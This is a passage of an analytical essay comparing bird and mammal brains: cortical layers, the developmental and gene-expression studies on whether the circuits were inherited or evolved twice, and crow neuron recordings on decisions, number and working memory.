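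Reeler mice also seem to behave largely normally, as far as researchers can test. They learned to swim towards a striped pattern marking a hidden platform as quickly as ordinary mice did, and remembered the task months later. In an eight-armed maze, they started out worse but caught up with training. They explore new surroundings with their whiskers in the usual way. Guy and Staiger conclude that layers have no function of their own in processing information, and that the circuit matters rather than how its cells are arranged.

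That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. The mutation also damages the cerebellum and makes the mice very unsteady, which rules out many demanding tests. The experiments mainly concern perception and simple learning, and nobody has shown that these mice can do anything like a crow's planning. Reeler mice are also worse at telling the angles of lines apart, and more of the cells in their visual cortex respond regardless of angle. In the touch cortex, input from the thalamus is weaker, and the local circuit compensates with stronger recurrent excitation, weaker inhibition or both. Any defect is hard to attribute to the missing layers, because reelin also affects how synapses work in adults. Guy and Staiger suggest comparing reeler mice with mice that lose reelin only after their layers have formed.

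Layers may still be a good way to pack a circuit into a small space. They keep connections short and similar in length, which helps signals arrive together. An extra millimetre of typical cortical fibre delays a signal by about 0.77 milliseconds, and such delays could add up over several steps. A computer program doesn't have to pack its connections into a small space, and a programmer can control the timing of signals directly.

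The reeler mouse also makes it more plausible that the NCL could contain a cortex-like circuit without looking like cortex, but doesn't show that the NCL does. In the mouse, the genes that normally build a cortex still produce the same cells and connect them correctly, even though the cells are in the wrong places. A bird's NCL develops from different instructions, so only a detailed map of its internal connections could show how similar its circuit is to the cortex's.

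### What a wiring map can rule out

Because bird and mammal circuits are alike, Stacho and colleagues think the two groups probably compute in similar ways. The finch recordings give some support for this in the early stages of hearing. In general, though, similar wiring is weak evidence of similar computation, because circuits with the same connections can do different things.

Circuits with the same wiring can compute different things. In a simple model of a group of cells that excites itself, the group's activity at each step is *w* times its activity at the previous step, plus any new input. If *w* is 0.5, a burst of activity of size 10 falls to 5, then to 2.5, and soon disappears. If *w* is 1, the activity stays at 10 after the input has gone, so the circuit works as a memory. A tracer would reveal the same loop in both cases. A wiring diagram also doesn't show the rule by which *w*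 changes with experience.

Wiring is more useful for ruling algorithms out than for confirming them. Byrnes's proposal, for example, needs connections that carry predictions from higher areas to lower ones. Without them, birds could not run the algorithm as Byrnes describes it. The sensory DVR and the Wulst have plenty of such connections, so the wiring does not rule his proposal out. An algorithm that required layer 4 to work with little feedback, or single cells to branch across several layers, would fit the mammalian cortex but could not run unchanged in the bird circuits that anatomists have traced so far.

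## Whether the likeness was inherited or evolved twice

Birds and mammals could have similar circuits because their common ancestor had them, or because each group evolved them separately. Either answer would encourage someone who wants to copy the algorithm. An inherited circuit would have worked for more than 300 million years in animals as different as finches and people, so a programmer could look for the algorithm in the features that have stayed the same and ignore the rest. If the circuit evolved twice, that would suggest that few designs work, and engineers might arrive at one of them too.

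Both inferences can fail. Animals sometimes keep a feature because their embryos can't easily develop without it, even though something else would work as well. Two lineages could also evolve the same wiring but run different procedures on it.

Harvey Karten, who matched the clusters of the bird forebrain to cortical layers, thought birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. According to Quanta Magazine, Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing embryos. In Puelles's scheme, the embryonic pallium has four territories. The dorsal territory produces the neocortex in mammals and the hyperpallium in birds. Most of the DVR comes from the ventral territory, which in mammals produces much of the amygdala and the piriform cortex, an area that processes smells. If only structures from the same territory can be homologous,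 the visual part of a pigeon's DVR is more closely related to a mammal's smell cortex than to its visual cortex.

For decades, one group of researchers compared the wiring of adult brains and another compared embryos. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that combined the two kinds of evidence.

### The order in which neurons form

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, reasoned that if birds and mammals had inherited a circuit, their embryos should build it in the same place and order. They injected embryos with EdU, a molecule that cells build into their DNA when they copy it before dividing. Neurons don't divide, so those formed soon after the injection keep the label, and the researchers could later see where they had settled.

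The circuit has three types of neuron in all the animals compared: input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, integrator neurons combine them, and output neurons send the result out of the pallium. A mouse forms its output neurons first, in the deep layers of the cortex, then the input neurons of layer 4, then the integrators of layers 2 and 3. In the visual part of a chick's DVR, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form end up outside the circuit. In the hyperpallium, most neurons formed around the sixth and eighth days, and both groups included all three types, so a neuron's age did not predict its type.

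In geckos, the DVR formed its input neurons first, as in chicks, while the thin dorsal cortex formed its output neurons first, as in mice. This part of the study used only eight embryos, too few for statistics. If the result holds up, the common ancestor may already have formed a dorsal circuit in the mammalian order, which birds later lost.

The argument for separate evolution assumes that inherited circuits develop in the same way across species. García-Moreno and Molnár (2020) had already argued in *Variations of telencephalic development that paved the way for neocortical evolution* that developmental trajectories are fundamental to identifying homologies. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues support the assumption with the cerebellum, whose circuit forms in much the same sequence across the species they had tested earlier. This shows that the method can detect an inherited circuit, but it is only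 one case.

One of their own results also casts doubt on the assumption. Most neurons in Field L, the auditory part of the chick's DVR, formed late, unlike those in the visual part. Yet Stacho and colleagues found much the same circuit for hearing and vision in adult birds. If a different order of formation meant a separate origin, these two neighbouring circuits would also have evolved separately. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that evolution can change the timing without replacing the circuit. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues consider a similar alternative, in which the ancestor had the circuit and only its development changed. They think convergence is the simpler explanation, but acknowledge that their methods cannot rule out homology.

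They also used a mathematical model to study how different orders of development could lead to similar activity. They simulated randomly connected networks of 4,000 neurons for the mouse and 8,000 for the chick, adding neurons at the rates they had inferred from embryos. The eigenvalues of the table of connection strengths work like the number *w* in a group of cells that excites itself. Activity dies away if the eigenvalues are all small, and can sustain itself once some exceed 1. Both networks passed this point and produced similar irregular spontaneous activity, despite their different orders of development. The model can't explain why mammals and birds have the same specific wiring, because its wiring was random.

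### Comparing cells by the genes they use

Two neurons can occupy the same place in a circuit and still be different kinds of cell. Researchers tell the kinds apart with single-cell RNA sequencing. Every cell in an animal has nearly the same genes, but it makes RNA copies only of those it is using. Researchers count each gene's RNA copies in thousands of separate cells, and software groups cells with similar counts into types.

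Rueda-Alaña and colleagues sequenced 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early in development. When they pooled the cells from both species, software sorted the excitatory neurons into six groups, and four of these each consisted almost entirely of cells from one species. All four groups of inhibitory neurons contained cells from both species. Only one type of chick excitatory neuron closely resembled any mouse type.

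*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole chicken pallium. In the 2024 preprint, Zaremba and colleagues counted 91,829 cells from adults and 142,429 from eight embryonic stages, and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Three statistical methods matched nearly every inhibitory cell type in the chicken with one in the mouse.

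Birds and mammals have similar types of inhibitory cells, but the proportions and positions of these cells have changed a good deal, which could well affect what the circuits compute. The family that includes VIP cells makes up only about 6% of the chicken's inhibitory neurons but is common in the mammalian pallium. One type is confined to a small part of the amygdala in mammals but is abundant across the whole chicken pallium.

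Excitatory neurons in the hippocampal region match well across species, but many others do not. Karten's scheme pairs the DVR's input neurons with layer 4, and the gene RORB is active in both. But when Zaremba and colleagues compared many genes at once, the DVR's input neurons most resembled cells in the piriform cortex. An earlier study of output neurons, *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues*, also found that single genes can be unreliable evidence of a match. It tested six genes typical of the deep cortical layers, and only two had the pattern that Karten's scheme predicts.

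The atlas also undermines a simple version of Puelles's rule. The nidopallium, which makes up most of the DVR, and the hyperpallium come from different embryonic territories. Their neurons remain mostly distinct until just before hatching, but in adults several of their cell types are practically indistinguishable. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes this convergence, since the two regions do equivalent work for different senses. Similar profiles in adults therefore don't prove a common origin, even within one brain.

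The first two studies also disagreed about intermediate progenitors, dividing cells that increase the number of neurons in the mammalian cortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent in early chick embryos. Zaremba and colleagues, who also sampled later stages of chick development, found one, although these cells probably divide less than their mammalian counterparts. This disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on the absence of a cell type at one stage.

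### Chicken DNA in mouse brains

The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), compared how cells control their genes. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that help turn on nearby genes in particular types of cell. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short sequences within enhancers, and a characteristic combination of these binding sites marks a cell type. That combination can survive 320 million years of separate evolution, even if the rest of the enhancer has changed too much for anyone to line up the bird and mammal versions letter by letter.

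Hecker and colleagues trained separate neural networks on data from mice, humans and chickens. Each network received DNA sequences that were accessible in some cell types and tightly packed in others, and learned to predict the cell type from the sequence alone. The researchers then gave chicken sequences to the mouse and human networks and noted which mammalian cell type each network predicted.

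They also calculated how much each letter of DNA contributed to a prediction. If a chicken network and a mouse network rely on the same letters, they have probably learned the same combination of binding sites. For one enhancer in astrocytes, a kind of supporting cell, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.63. The correlation between the mouse's astrocyte scores and the chicken's scores for a different kind of supporting cell was −0.25.

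Supporting cells and inhibitory neurons matched almost one to one between species, while excitatory neurons usually matched several types loosely. The strongest excitatory match was between neurons in the chicken's mesopallium and those in layer 6, the deepest layer of the mammalian cortex. The 2024 preprint also described a match between the cortex's upper layers and a cell type found in the chicken's nidopallium and hyperpallium, but the published abstract mentions only the deep-layer match.

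To test the predictions, the researchers joined chicken enhancers to a gene for a glowing protein and used a virus to carry them into mouse brains. An enhancer from the mesopallium produced a faint glow in the deep layers of the cortex. One from the nidopallium and hyperpallium produced a glow in layers 2 and 3 and in the piriform cortex. Mouse neurons apparently still have the proteins needed to respond to some chicken enhancers in a cell-specific way. But the test covered only two enhancers, and the mesopallium enhancer also produced a strong glow in the hippocampus and thalamus, which may be a side effect of the virus. A shared enhancer code is also weak evidence about a neuron's job, because it helps determine which genes the cell uses, not which signals it receives.

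### Three ways to read the results

Wiring, embryonic origin and gene activity often point to different mammalian counterparts for the same part of a bird's brain. The last column of the table follows Zaremba and colleagues.

| Part of the bird pallium | Main role | Counterpart by wiring | Counterpart by embryonic territory | Most similar gene activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input areas of the nidopallium | Input | Layer 4 | Piriform cortex and amygdala | Piriform cortex |
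| Mesopallium | Integration | Layers 2 and 3 | Claustrum (a thin sheet under the cortex) and insular cortex | Claustrum and deep cortical layers |
| Arcopallium | Output | Layers 5 and 6 | Amygdala | Amygdala, with some likeness to layer 5 |
| Input area of the hyperpallium | Input | Layer 4 | Neocortex | Layers 4 and 5, though weakly |

Cells in the mesopallium mostly connect to other parts of the forebrain, as cells in layers 2 and 3 do, but some have gene profiles like those of layer 6 cells that project to the thalamus. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that the same circuits can be built from different cell types.

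This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy an algorithm, because if different cells can do the same job, many of their molecular details may be optional. But no one has shown in enough detail that the cells do the same job. So far, the resemblance is mainly in how they connect.

Karten's view of a common origin has lost some of its support. The output cells of the arcopallium and the input cells of the hyperpallium show some of the likeness it predicts. But studies of many genes did not support its central comparison, between the DVR's input cells and layer 4. A defender could say that the ancestor had the circuit, and that its connections stayed the same while its cells, their birthplace and their order of development changed. But then it is hard to say what birds and mammals inherited, other than a tendency to connect cells in that pattern.

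Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on the timing of neurons, favours convergence. So does Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University and thinks the papers vindicate Puelles. The evidence that the DVR and the neocortex come from different territories supports their view. But García-Moreno also told Quanta that "none of them was wrong," referring to both older camps.

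Onur Güntürkün thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better, although they also partly fit Puelles's. Hecker and colleagues suggest a view that combines the two, in which the common ancestor had cells with some of the control codes now found in the neocortex, and each lineage modified these codes or used them in new types of cell. The parts would then be ancient, but their arrangement would be at least partly new. This view best explains the similar inhibitory cells and the scattered similarities among excitatory ones. It is also the easiest to fit to almost any result, so it needs more specific predictions.

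Evidence from amphibians doesn't settle whether the likeness was inherited or evolved twice. Nobody has described the three-station circuit in amphibians, which Rueda-Alaña and colleagues take as a sign that it arose separately in different lineages. Hecker and colleagues note that amphibians lack cells resembling those of the neocortex, and infer that such cells first appeared in the common ancestor of birds, reptiles and mammals. Both readings are possible because the amphibian line split off before that ancestor lived.

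VIB, the Belgian research institute where Hecker works, reports that his team is extending its networks to fish and several more mammals (*A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution*). If the codes shared by chickens and mice also turn up in fish, they are older than the circuits in dispute and can't be evidence that the ancestor of birds and mammals had those circuits.

All three studies also used chickens rather than crows, and the work on the timing of neurons concerned sensory circuits, so they are only indirect evidence about how planning evolved. The review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four "hard-to-replace" features for complex cognition that it says evolved convergently in clever birds and mammals: an area like the prefrontal cortex, large numbers of associative neurons in the pallium, a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas, and flexible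 mechanisms for working memory. Güntürkün could be right that the sensory circuits owe a lot to a common ancestor even if the machinery for planning evolved twice.

### How independent the two lineages were

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who co-wrote the study of when neurons form, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. This apt comparison weakens the case that few designs would work, because birds and bats evolved flight separately but both started with forelimbs that contained the same main bones. It is therefore not very surprising that both have one pair of wings supported by arm bones. Insects, which started with other parts, have wings without bones.

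Birds and mammals both inherited a pallium from their common ancestor, along with neurons that use glutamate to excite other cells, neurons that use GABA to inhibit them, and similar stem cells for producing both kinds. Even lampreys, jawless fish whose line split off much earlier, have inhibitory neurons that form below the pallium and migrate into it, as they do in mammals. Zaremba and colleagues matched one type of excitatory neuron in chickens, mice and turtles, which suggests that their common ancestor had cells like those in the deepest part of layer 6 of the mammalian cortex.

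The ancestor probably also had the pallium's main input, sensory signals from the thalamus, so later lineages didn't have to evolve it themselves. According to *The proto-cortical amygdala*, major connections from the thalamus to the amygdala and cortex became established and expanded during the transition from amphibian-like animals to the first reptiles, birds and mammals.

When two lineages share the same circuit design, their agreement is weaker evidence that few designs work if both inherited the same starting cells and connections. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose a hundred designs would work equally well and each lineage adopts one at random. They would agree only one time in a hundred, so if they did agree, far fewer than a hundred designs probably work. But if the ancestor's cells and connections made only five of the hundred easy to evolve, and each lineage adopted one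 of those five, they would agree one time in five even though all hundred designs still work.

How closely the designs agree also matters. Almost any device that responds to its surroundings needs parts that take in signals, combine them and send out a result, so sharing those three stations is weak evidence of a rare design. The grid of columns that Stacho and colleagues found is a more specific similarity. But bird brains differ from mammal brains in sending more feedback to their input neurons and in connecting those neurons directly to the striatum. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* argues that the direct connection could affect function, because birds rely more than mammals on sensory signals from the pallium to the striatum when choosing actions.

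Byrnes's claim is about a learning procedure, which may have a different evolutionary history from the circuits that use it. The common ancestor's neurons presumably already changed their connections with experience. Birds and mammals could have inherited the rule governing those changes and then evolved new circuits that use it, in which case the circuits would be convergent and the algorithm homologous. Alternatively, each lineage could have changed the rule while keeping much of the wiring. None of the three studies measured how connections change with learning, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

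Tosches says there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates". The qualification matters because the limits could come from what vertebrates inherited rather than from what intelligence requires. Octopuses solve puzzles and escape from tanks with brains that share little with vertebrate brains beyond being made of neurons. Bradley Colquitt, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, thinks that working out how they do it might reveal constraints that apply to all animals. Finding the same learning procedure in octopuses would be much stronger evidence that few designs work than finding another match between a bird and a mammal.

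## Whether bird and primate neurons carry out the same computations

Researchers study what a brain's circuits do with their signals by recording from neurons while an animal works on a problem. Andreas Nieder's laboratory at the University of Tübingen has done this with carrion crows for more than a decade. The crows perform tasks much like those given to monkeys while electrodes record single neurons in the NCL, the bird's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex.

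### Two crows judging moving dots

In October 2026, Nieder and Philipp Schmidbauer published a crow version of a test that researchers have long used to study decisions in monkeys and people. A crow watches dots on a touchscreen, some moving together to the left or right and the rest moving at random. The test is harder when a lower percentage of the dots move together, a measure called coherence. The crow pecks a target on the left or right of the screen and gets a mealworm if it chooses correctly. It has enough time to wait until it is confident.

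*Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that two adult male crows each practised for more than 100 sessions before the researchers collected data. The crows then responded after 235 milliseconds on average, about half the time monkeys and people took in earlier studies. *Scientists Discover Crows Make Decisions Twice As Fast as Humans* (SciTechDaily, 2026) reports that they were right nearly 100% of the time when the motion was clear and did better than chance even when it was hard to see.

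Schmidbauer and Nieder also recorded from 248 neurons in the NCL. About 70 milliseconds after the dots started moving, and about 170 milliseconds before the response, the neurons' firing began to differ depending on which side the crow would choose. *Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making* (Schmidbauer, 2026) reports that the activity predicted the choice even when the crow was wrong and when all the dots moved at random, so the neurons were not simply tracking the motion on the screen. Their firing increased with the strength of the motion but had reached about the same level on easy and hard trials by the time the crow responded.

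Neurons in monkeys behave similarly to those in birds. According to *The Influence of Spatiotemporal Structure of Noisy Stimuli in Decision Making*, cells in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's cortex respond to particular directions of motion, and cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and the frontal eye fields combine this evidence into a decision. In *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans*, Nieder told Live Science that evolution "may have independently developed similar solutions to the same computational problem".

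Only two crows took part, so nobody knows how typical they are of the species. The claim that they decide twice as fast as primates is also rough, because the times for monkeys and people come from earlier studies, not a side-by-side test. Monkeys usually answer by moving their eyes, while the crows had to peck. The display matters too, since Wagener and Nieder had previously found that crows tell directions apart best when the dots move at a moderate speed of 16 degrees of visual angle per second. The similar pattern of firing is better evidence than the difference in speed, because it depends less on these details of the experiment.

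### Adding up noisy evidence

Psychologists explain choices like these with a model called evidence accumulation, and Schmidbauer reports that it fits the crows' behaviour well. In the model, a running total, x, starts at zero. At each moment, the brain subtracts the firing of cells that prefer leftward motion from the firing of cells that prefer rightward motion, and adds the result to x. Some of these results favour the wrong direction, because the dots and the neurons are noisy. The animal chooses right when x reaches an upper bound, A, and left when x reaches a lower bound, −A.

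If the dots are moving right, the change in x over a short time Δt is

Δx = vΔt + z√Δt

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, and z is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this amount of noise, the model predicts

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2Av))

mean decision time = (A/v) × tanh(Av)

The function tanh is close to Av when Av is small, and levels off at 1 when Av is large.

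Suppose that v is 20 times the coherence (the 20 is invented, as are the bounds below). If 3% of the dots move together, v is 0.6. In one millisecond, the drift adds only 0.0006 to the total, while the noise typically moves it up or down by about 0.03, or fifty times as much. One millisecond of evidence is therefore almost useless. Over many milliseconds, the noise partly cancels out while the drift keeps adding up, so an animal that waits longer is right more often.

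| Invented animal | Drift (v) | Bound (A) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bound | 0.6 | 0.3 | 59% | 89 ms |
| High bound | 0.6 | 0.6 | 67% | 345 ms |
| Low bound, better evidence | 1.2 | 0.3 | 67% | 86 ms |

All three animals run the same algorithm with different settings. A low bound makes an animal faster but less accurate, so it can't alone explain how crows could be faster than monkeys and just as accurate. Better evidence could explain it. In the last row, an animal that gets evidence twice as good from the same dots, perhaps because its visual system detects motion better, matches the accuracy of the animal with the high bound in a quarter of the time.

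The other way is to shorten the delays outside the decision, such as the time signals take to travel from the eye and the time muscles take to move. Cutting 100 milliseconds from these delays would make the animal respond 100 milliseconds sooner and just as accurately. Short delays are plausible in a small, densely packed brain. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Pigeons better at multitasking than humans* describes an experiment in which pigeons and people took the same test of switching between two tasks. The pigeons were as quick as the people and sometimes quicker, and the researchers suspected that the birds' closely packed neurons were the reason.

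High accuracy on easy trials doesn't show where an animal sets its bound. In the example, v is 10 at 50% coherence, so the animal with the low bound is right 99.8% of the time after 30 milliseconds, and the one with the high bound is almost never wrong after 60. To find out whether crows trade accuracy for speed, researchers would need to compare them with monkeys on weak motion, using the same display.

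The model also accounts for the trials with no coherent motion. The drift is zero on these trials, but noise still carries the total to one of the bounds, after an average of A² seconds. Neurons that represent the total would therefore predict the choice, as the NCL neurons did, even though the screen contained no evidence for it.

Pigeons may accumulate evidence too. In *Unihemispheric Evidence Accumulation in Pigeons*, Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) fitted nine pigeons with helmets whose shutters could block either eye. The pigeons had to peck a green light before it turned red 100 to 600 milliseconds later. They succeeded more often when the green light lasted longer, with an estimated success rate of 50% at about 450 milliseconds. This is weaker evidence than the crow recordings, because success would also rise with duration if the pigeons decided immediately but their pecks took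 varying amounts of time to land.

When Wittek and colleagues switched which eye a pigeon could see with partway through a trial, the pigeon seemed to start again with the other half of its brain. Birds lack the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres in people and monkeys. If birds do add up evidence in this way, they may keep two totals under time pressure, and a program could easily merge these into one.

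### Neurons tuned to numbers

The dot test requires only a choice between two directions. Crows and monkeys also have neurons that respond to the number of items in a set, which is a more abstract property. In *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, Ditz and Nieder (2020) trained two crows to look at one to four dots, remember the number for a second, and respond when the same number appeared again. The dots appeared either all at once or one after another. Ditz and Nieder varied the dots' size, spacing and timing so that the crows could rely only on number.

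Many of the 376 recorded NCL neurons fired most for one particular number, called the neuron's preferred number. A neuron that fired most for three, for instance, fired less for two or four and less still for one. This overlap between the responses to neighbouring numbers could explain why the crows confused them more often than distant ones. When the crows made mistakes, the neurons' responses to their preferred numbers fell to about 80% of the usual level, so the crows probably relied on these neurons or on others that received the same signals.

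While the dots were on the screen, 64 neurons were selective for number when the dots came in sequence and 45 when they came together. Only 13 neurons belonged to both groups, not many more than expected by chance, and the numbers they responded to most in the two formats didn't match. But during the one-second delay, 37 neurons represented the number in either format. A computer program trained on delay activity in one format could also identify the number in the other, with about 43% to 45% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The NCL seems to receive two sensory codes for number and convert them into a common one before the crow uses it.

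Monkeys have number neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Recordings from the parietal cortex also suggest that some of these neurons handle only one format and others handle both. In a later study, Nieder's team taught crows to peck one to five times in response to either dots or a written numeral. The Transmitter's *Number-associated neurons help crows link values to symbols* reports that the team found 133 number neurons, most of which responded similarly to dots and numerals.

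Crows and monkeys also misjudge numbers in the same ways. *Bayesian integration mechanisms underlie numerical judgments in monkeys and crows* (Jannasch, 2026) lists three shared biases. Their judgments vary more for larger numbers, both species overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones, and each judgment shifts towards the numbers in previous trials. One Bayesian model reproduces all three biases by combining what the animal has just seen with an expectation based on recent trials. It gives the expectation more weight when the animal's view is uncertain.

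Two species could make the same mistakes using different procedures. In *Selective Encoding of Priors for Flexible Categorization But Not Bayesian Inference*, Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2026) point out that an expectation can shift the boundary between two answers by a fixed amount, however uncertain the evidence is. People and monkeys use both this strategy and the Bayesian one, in which the shift depends on the uncertainty. To tell whether crows and monkeys show similar biases for the same reason, researchers would need to vary the uncertainty and check that the bias changes with it.

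Monkeys and crows differ in their response times on the number task. In *Neural Dynamics of Numerical Cognition*, a 2026 dissertation from Tübingen, the two species were about equally accurate. But when the animals had to reject several test displays before the right number appeared, the monkeys became slower with each display while the crows became faster. Software could also extract information about the number and the stage of the trial from the monkeys' response times, but not from the crows'. The two species may represent number with similar neurons but use different procedures to decide based on that information.

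### Several colours in working memory

The best-matched comparison of neurons concerns working memory. In *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations* (2021), Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues gave two crows a task designed for macaques. A crow saw two to five coloured squares for 0.8 seconds, then a blank screen for a second, then the same squares with one colour changed. The crow had to peck the changed square.

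The crows were right 96% of the time when the changed square was alone on its side of the screen, 78% when that side had two squares, and 58% when it had three. Extra squares on the other side made little difference. Monkeys show the same pattern, and Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, estimated that both species can hold about four items.

Hahn and colleagues recorded 362 NCL neurons to find out why extra squares interfere. They suspected divisive normalisation, a gain-control operation in which neurons divide their responses by the activity of their neighbours. In the simplest case, a neuron's response to two squares is the average of its responses to each one alone. Suppose a neuron fires 30 times a second for a red square in the position where it responds most strongly, and 10 times for a blue one. A second square elsewhere would produce 20 on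 its own. With both present, the neuron fires 25 times a second if the first square is red and 15 if it is blue. The difference between red and blue shrinks from 20 to 10, so the colour is harder to read from the neuron's firing.

This predicts that adding the second square should change the neuron's response by half the difference between its responses to each square alone, so plotting the change against that difference should give a slope of 0.5. The measured slope was 0.47 while the squares were visible and 0.50 during the delay. Hahn and colleagues conclude that models of working memory based on monkey cortex can also apply to an area without cortical layers.

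The researchers also found neurons that distinguished the colours only when a second square was present. For these neurons, the slopes were 0.19 and close to zero. The researchers suggest that the crows paid more attention to one square, which gave it more weight in the division. But the experiment didn't control the crows' attention, so it couldn't test this. Normalisation is also weak evidence of a special link between crows and monkeys, since fruit flies have it too.

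It is less clear how the memory survives the delay. Hahn and colleagues found that different neurons represented the colours for short periods. They saw none that kept firing throughout the delay, as some neurons do in classic studies of monkeys. Yet *Neuronal Correlates of Spatial Working Memory in the Endbrain of Crows* (Rinnert, Kirschhock and Nieder, 2019) reports NCL neurons whose activity steadily represented a location for the whole delay and predicted the crow's choice. Brain rhythms, which help control what enters and stays in a monkey's working memory, have not been studied in crows performing this task.

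Small changes to a task can also alter what neurons appear to represent. In one study, monkeys did a task similar to Hahn and colleagues', and their prefrontal neurons represented location but carried almost no information about colour. If results from the same species and brain area can differ this much, a difference or similarity between crows and monkeys may reflect the task rather than the brain.

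### Rules, categories and faint lights

Neurons in the NCL can also represent what an animal should do with what it sees. Lena Veit and Nieder showed crows an image and then had them choose between a matching image and a different one (Karbe, 2013, *Neurobiologists investigate neuronal basis of crows' intelligence*). A cue in each trial indicated which to pick. A blue circle or a sliding tone meant "same", while a red circle or a burst of noise meant "different" (Nautilus, *Why neuroscientists need to study the crow*).

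A blue circle and a sliding tone share only the rule they signal, so a neuron that responds alike to both is probably representing the rule. The researchers could often tell from the activity of NCL neurons which rule a crow was following before it chose. Neuroscience News reports that the crows soon applied the rules to new images as well, so they hadn't just memorised the answers. Researchers had earlier found neurons for the same two rules in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

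Prefrontal neurons in monkeys and NCL neurons in birds also group stimuli into categories the animal has learned. In one experiment, crows sorted stimuli by length. When the researchers retrained a crow to sort the same stimuli into more categories, its NCL activity changed to fit the new boundaries. This result is especially relevant to Byrnes's claim about a shared learning procedure because it shows something of how neurons change as a crow learns, while most of these studies record from animals that already know the task.

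In a 2020 experiment on sensory awareness, Nieder's team trained two crows to signal with a head movement whether they had seen a figure on a screen. Some figures were bright and some trials had none, but other figures were so faint that the crows reported seeing the same figure only part of the time. The team recorded 480 NCL neurons during the task. According to *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (Nieder, 2020), early activity mainly followed the brightness of the figure, while later activity predicted what the crow would report. The later activity also tended to appear when a crow reported a figure that wasn't there.

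Researchers had previously found such activity only in primates, in the cerebral cortex. Nieder concludes in *Researchers show conscious processes in birds' brains for the first time* (2020) that the neurons "produce subjective experiences", but the recordings can be explained without assuming that. In the accumulation model, a faint figure produces a small drift, and noise largely determines whether the total reaches the bound for "yes". Neurons that represent the total late in the process would predict the crow's reports, including false ones, whether or not the crow experienced anything. A simple electronic detector with a noisy sensor and a threshold would behave the same way.

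The experiment adds to the evidence about computation, regardless of what crows experience. In both crows and primates, the brain first represents the stimulus and then something closer to a judgment about it. But many procedures have these two stages, so this similarity doesn't establish that crows and primates carry out the same computation.

### Different mechanisms behind the same firing

Rising activity in the NCL and LIP does not prove that neurons there accumulate evidence, because neurons can appear to accumulate evidence when they do not. *Complexity Reduction of Rate-Equations Models for Two-Choice Decision-Making* says the accumulation model describes choices and response times so well in many experiments that it is plausible to think neurons accumulate evidence. The rising activity seems to confirm this inference from behaviour.

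Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second until some moment in each trial, then jumps to 50 and stays there until the animal responds. The time of the jump varies, and it tends to be earlier when the motion is stronger. The firing rate never rises gradually within a trial, but the average over 100 trials climbs smoothly, climbs faster for stronger motion, and reaches 50 by the time of the response. These same three features look like evidence accumulation in the crow's NCL.

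Researchers can distinguish jumps from gradual accumulation by recording many neurons at once, because their combined activity shows what happens in a single trial. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* did this with hundreds of LIP neurons in monkeys watching moving dots. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity drifted towards the eventual choice with random fluctuations, as the model predicts, and helped to explain what the monkeys chose and when. Recording many NCL neurons at once would allow the same test in crows.

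Even if monkeys, rats and crows all really accumulate evidence, they could do it with different circuits. In rodents, neuroscientists have found neurons that fire one after another, in an order that depends on the animal's choice. They had previously assumed that neurons keep the total by firing continuously. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* (2026) describes two circuits that could pass a total along such a sequence. In one, two chains of neurons compete, and their relative firing represents the evidence. In the other, the location of the activity in the network represents the evidence.

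The algorithm itself might also be different. *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain* tests another algorithm against behaviour and recordings from monkeys in the moving-dot task. This algorithm works with probabilities and feeds its results back into the calculation. If more than one algorithm can account for the same monkey data, finding similar data in crows won't identify which one the two species share.

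Rising activity also occurs outside the cortex and its bird counterparts. *Parsing Heterogeneous Striatal Activity* notes that the activity of some neurons in the monkey's caudate, a part of the striatum, depends on choice, time and strength of motion in the same way. This activity might help to form the decision or might only reflect a decision that other areas are making. Likewise, neurons in the NCL could be adding up the evidence or receiving the total from somewhere else, such as the striatum.

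The tasks may also make brains look more alike. If every trial is equally hard, adding up evidence until it reaches a fixed bound gives the fastest average decision for any chosen level of accuracy. Two animals that practise until they do the task well may well end up using something close to this method, even if they learned it by different rules. Experimenters also reward crows and monkeys for the same few responses, then look for neurons that distinguish those responses.

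The Scientist's *Number selective neurons found in untrained crows brains* describes number-selective neurons in crows that had never learned a number task, so training doesn't fully explain these neurons. But those crows had spent their lives looking at groups of objects, and any good visual system might come to represent number.

The learning programs of Saxe and colleagues and of Lian and Burkitt developed codes like those of the sensory cortex, although none of them copied a cortical column. If quite different learners develop similar codes because they receive similar data, then similar codes in crows and monkeys are only modest evidence that the animals learn in the same way.

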